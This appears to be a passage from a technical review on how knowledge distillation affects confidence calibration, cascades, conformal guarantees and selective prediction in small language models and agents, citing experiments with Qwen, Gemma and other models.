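| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

For Qwen2.5-0.5B the floor is 0.276, and temperature scaling got almost down to it. Platt scaling did far better, but the corrected confidence is still useless for choosing which answers to check because its AUROC is near 0.5. The problem is easier to miss in Gemma3-12B, which is accurate and states nearly calibrated confidence, yet that confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Google trained the Gemma 3 models by distillation, but Shen had no undistilled versions to compare them with.

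### Moving a threshold to another model or task

The median stated confidence in Shen's experiments was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept at least half the answers of every model, including one that was right 22% of the time. All the models stated similar levels of confidence, and the larger ones were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy came closer to that level.

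A confidence threshold that works for a model on one task may not work for the same model on another. The best temperature for correcting Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. These temperatures change a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.91 on ARC and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, show when a threshold can survive a change of model. Let $\epsilon$ be the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy at that confidence, and let $q_\tau$ be the share of answers with confidence $C$ at or above the threshold $\tau$. Then

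$$P(\text{right}\mid C\ge\tau)\;\ge\;\tau-\frac{\epsilon}{q_\tau}$$

For any perfectly calibrated model, a confidence threshold of 0.9 guarantees at least 90% accuracy among accepted answers. In the invented example, only 72.2% of accepted answers are right, so the student's average calibration error must be at least 0.17. A low average error can still mislead, because the guarantee weakens as the system accepts a smaller share of answers. With an average error of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.9, the guaranteed accuracy is 86% if the system accepts half the answers but only 70% if it accepts a tenth of them.

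Their cascade fits a separate temperature to each model and accepts the small model's answer if its corrected confidence reaches the large model's overall accuracy. Replacing the small model only requires refitting its temperature and recomputing a few statistics. They tested the cascade with Ministral-3-8B, which Mistral made by distillation, as the small model and Gemma-4-26B as the large one. On MMLU, the small model alone was right 75.9% of the time and the large model 79.1%. The cascade reached 80.6% while calling the large model on roughly 48% of the questions. It could beat the large model because it sometimes combined the two models' outputs.

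An alternative cascade based on the margin between answer options reached 79.8% at about the same cost. So for a fixed pair of models, a well-chosen threshold on an ordinary confidence score provides most of the benefit, and calibration matters more when the models change.

The theory behind the shared threshold assumes that the larger model's error rate does not depend on the small model's confidence. In practice, questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. The assumption may be especially doubtful when the larger model is the small model's teacher, because the small model may have learned some of the teacher's mistakes.

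### Risk and coverage on small models

Phalod tested whether a small model can improve its confidence estimates by checking its own answer. The model first chose the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. A second prompt then asked whether that answer was correct, and the probability of "True" served as the confidence. Phalod also tried the total log-probability of each option, which needs no second prompt. The table gives the ARC-Challenge results.

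| Model | Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Risk at 0.8 coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | average log-probability | 0.557 | 0.119 | 0.485 | 0.002 |
| | self-check | 0.765 | 0.272 | 0.431 | 0.096 |
| | total log-probability | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | average log-probability | 0.555 | 0.166 | 0.369 | 0.009 |
| | self-check | 0.886 | 0.239 | 0.271 | 0.463 |
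| | total log-probability | 0.753 | 0.155 | 0.235 | 0.334 |

At an error rate of 10%, the self-check raised the share of questions the 7B model could answer from under 1% to 46%. Much of this gain reflects a weak baseline, since using the total log-probability already raised the share to 33%. For the 1.5B model, the self-check was hardly better than the total log-probability. The total log-probability is also used to select its own set of answers, which may be more accurate, so its lower risk at 0.8 coverage does not show that it ranks answers better.

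The self-check improved ranking but made calibration worse for both models, so a deployer would have to recalibrate its scores before treating a threshold of 0.9 as 90% accuracy. It was much less useful on TruthfulQA, where the 7B model could answer only 0.3% of the questions at 10% error, compared with 11.8% using the total log-probability. A model that has learned a common misconception will probably also rate it as correct when checking its own answer.

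How the model gives its answer can matter more than the source of its confidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.2% of ARC questions correctly when Phalod scored the text of each option, and 87.9% when Shen asked for a letter. Accepting every answer in Shen's format would give an error rate of about 12%, while getting the error rate down to 20% in Phalod's required rejecting about a third of the questions, even with the best source of confidence.

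The only DeepSeek-R1 student Phalod tested, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, got 27.8% of the ARC questions right, close to chance, and none of the confidence scores separated its wrong answers from its right ones. But DeepSeek had trained the model to write out its reasoning, and the test scored its answers without letting it do so. The other models also differ from it in family and training history, so Phalod cautions that the experiments do not isolate the effect of distillation.

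Phalod's methods all need token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get them, but a hosted version of the same model may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or none at all. A deployer should therefore check what is available for the exact model and service they plan to use. Without token probabilities, the remaining options are stated confidence, which Shen used because deployed systems often lack token probabilities, and repeated sampling, which takes more compute.

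Even when token probabilities are available, those at the end of a long reasoning trace may be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Once the trace has reached a result, the model usually copies it into the final answer with a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Students and undistilled models of the same size

Isolating the effect of distillation requires comparing the student with its teacher and with a model of the student's size trained without a teacher. Abbasi (2026) made this comparison in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, using networks that identify which of 102 web services produced an encrypted connection. The teacher was an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total, and each student had about 101,000.

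The table reports the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) describes AURC as a single-number summary of how well a confidence score supports selective prediction. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives every service equal weight. The last column shows how well a score computed from the logits separated services that were in the training data from services that were not.

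| Model | Macro-F1 | AURC | AUROC for unfamiliar services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.860 | 0.012 | 0.836 |
| Small network, no teacher | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.835 |
| Student, distilled at $T=1$ | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.834 |
| Student, distilled at $T=4$ | 0.790 | 0.023 | 0.809 |
| Small network, label smoothing | 0.797 | 0.023 | 0.814 |

At a distillation temperature of 1, the student was no better or worse at selective prediction than the same network trained on labels alone. The teacher was so accurate that its soft targets were close to ordinary labels, so the student had little more to learn from them. Both small networks had a higher AURC than the teacher, partly because they made more errors.

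At a temperature of 4, the student picked up some of the teacher's behaviour, including its weakness at recognising unfamiliar services that resembled familiar ones. The student's AUROC on this task was 0.788, compared with 0.805 for the teacher and 0.846 for the undistilled network.

Overconfidence also passed from teacher to student. Abbasi trained some teachers with an artificial clue that narrowed the 102 services to about 13 and was right at least 90% of the time. Students distilled from these teachers never saw the clue, but their ECE was about 0.009 higher than that of students with ordinary teachers. The effect is small, but no one could have found its cause by examining a student's training data.

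The result for unfamiliar services depended on which score was used. When Abbasi used the networks' internal features instead of their logits, the teacher's AUROC was 0.073 higher than the undistilled network's, and the student distilled at a temperature of 4 gained most of that advantage. Label smoothing, which needs no teacher, produced a larger gain than distillation. These are small classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so the findings may not apply to language models.

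### Guarantees that a weak student makes uninformative

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time, even if the model is poorly calibrated. It takes the probability that the model assigned to the right answer on each question in a labelled calibration set, then finds a cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new question, the set includes every option whose probability is at or above the cut-off. The guarantee holds if the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

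Suppose a student always assigns a probability of 0.97 to its chosen option and 0.01 to each of the other three, and is right 70% of the time. A cut-off of 0.97 would include the right answer only 70% of the time, so the method has to lower the cut-off to 0.01 to meet its guarantee. Every set then contains all four options and gives the user no information about which one is right.

A student with the same accuracy could do better if its probabilities showed which alternative was plausible. If it gave 0.70 to its first choice, 0.22 to its second and 0.04 to each of the others, and those probabilities matched how often each was correct, sets of two options would be enough. Huang notes that conformal prediction tends to give uninformative sets when the model is small or otherwise weak. Huang proposes using the small model's decision only when a test indicates that it matches the large model's,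 and sending the remaining questions to the large model. This guarantee, too, covers only agreement with the large model, which may be wrong.

Another kind of guarantee limits the error rate among accepted answers. Shen counts the errors among calibration answers above a candidate confidence threshold and computes an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. For a single threshold chosen in advance, certifying an error rate below 10% takes at least 29 accepted answers, even if none are wrong. If 8% are wrong, it takes more than 600. Choosing the best of several thresholds requires a stricter limit and so more data.

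With 200 calibration questions per task, Shen could certify an error rate below 20% for only three of 22 combinations of model and task, and below 10% for none. The three were Qwen2.5-14B on both tasks and Qwen2.5-7B on ARC. Shen could not certify Gemma3-12B on ARC, although accepting all its test answers would have given an error rate of about 11%. A failure to certify can therefore mean that the calibration set was too small or unrepresentative by chance, or that the model is unsafe to use.

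These guarantees also hold only on average. Salem and colleagues set one threshold for all questions and then changed the mix of question types, and the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds for groups of questions removed the observed violations on ARC for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B stayed within the limit only because it answered no questions.

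### Student agents

An agent takes many steps, such as searching, running code and sending messages, and the deployer cares whether the whole task succeeds. Multiplying the confidences of the steps gives an estimate of that probability. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the task succeeds 36% of the time. If the student reports 98% confidence at each step, the estimate is 67%, so an error of three percentage points per step becomes 31 points over the task.

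Perfect calibration at every step would not solve the problem, because failures are rarely independent. Suppose 95% of an agent's steps succeed. If all the failures fall in the same 5% of tasks, the agent completes 95% of its tasks, but if each task contains exactly one failed step, it completes none. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proves that calibration at each step does not imply calibration over the whole task.

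In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Combining all the steps into one calibration figure also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. Checking only at the end may be too late, since the agent may already have sent a message or deleted a file.

To test directly whether a student agent keeps its teacher's calibration, researchers could run both agents on the same tasks, record their confidence at fixed points, and compare it with whether each task eventually succeeded. This remains largely untested, so deployers have no good reason to reuse a teacher agent's confidence thresholds for its student.

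### What to measure again after distillation

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher's accuracy but differ substantially in calibration. The most useful data for checking this are the student's own answers, labelled for correctness, on questions like those it will face. The deployer can use one part of the data to fit the correction and choose the threshold, and another part to test them. In the paper on the student-scoring cascade, the threshold was chosen on the evaluation data, and the paper says that a real deployment would need a separate set.

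The deployer should measure how many answers in the test part pass the threshold and how many of those are wrong. This is necessary even when only the distillation loss changes. In *Distilling What Matters*, GPT-2 students had nearly the same token accuracy, between 0.43 and 0.47, but their average confidence ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 depending on the loss. Risk fell as the threshold rose for all of them, so their confidence could be used to select answers. However, the same threshold would have accepted a different share of answers from each student.

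Comparisons between a distilled model and its teacher, or an undistilled model, should use the same coverage for both. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%, so the raw error rates do not show which model is better at choosing what to answer.

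Counting how many answers share the highest confidence also helps. Self-distillation can leave a model assigning a confidence near 1 to almost every answer, and recalibration cannot separate tied answers. Some recalibration methods create more ties. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression, which fits a step function, reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20 to about five, while Platt scaling kept them all.

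Refusals also need to be recounted, because distilled reasoning models may rarely decline to answer. A threshold outside the model can withhold answers instead. In the abstention experiments, the researchers used semantic entropy to decide which answers from ordinary models to withhold, and 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% for a model trained to abstain. They also found that training a model for accuracy with RL often weakened its own confidence signals, but that a probe refitted to the trained model still worked about as well. Distillation may have a similar effect, so a deployer should refit any probe on the student instead of reusing the teacher's.

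If the student decides which questions to delegate, the deployer should check individual decisions as well as the overall rate. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to choose between answering and delegating before attempting a question. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to answer 82.4% of mathematics questions and was able to solve 81.8%. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every question. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

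The training can also change which questions the model can solve. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on the decisions alone cut its mathematics performance to about a tenth of the original, so the labels of which questions it could solve were out of date by the end of training.

All these measurements become outdated as the data changes. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the reliability of confidence-based routing on shifted data as largely unexplored. In Abbasi's experiments, the small networks' macro-F1 fell from about 0.90 to 0.69 over 35 weeks as internet traffic changed. Checking only the flagged answers would not reveal such a decline among the answers that pass the threshold, so someone also has to check a random sample of those regularly.
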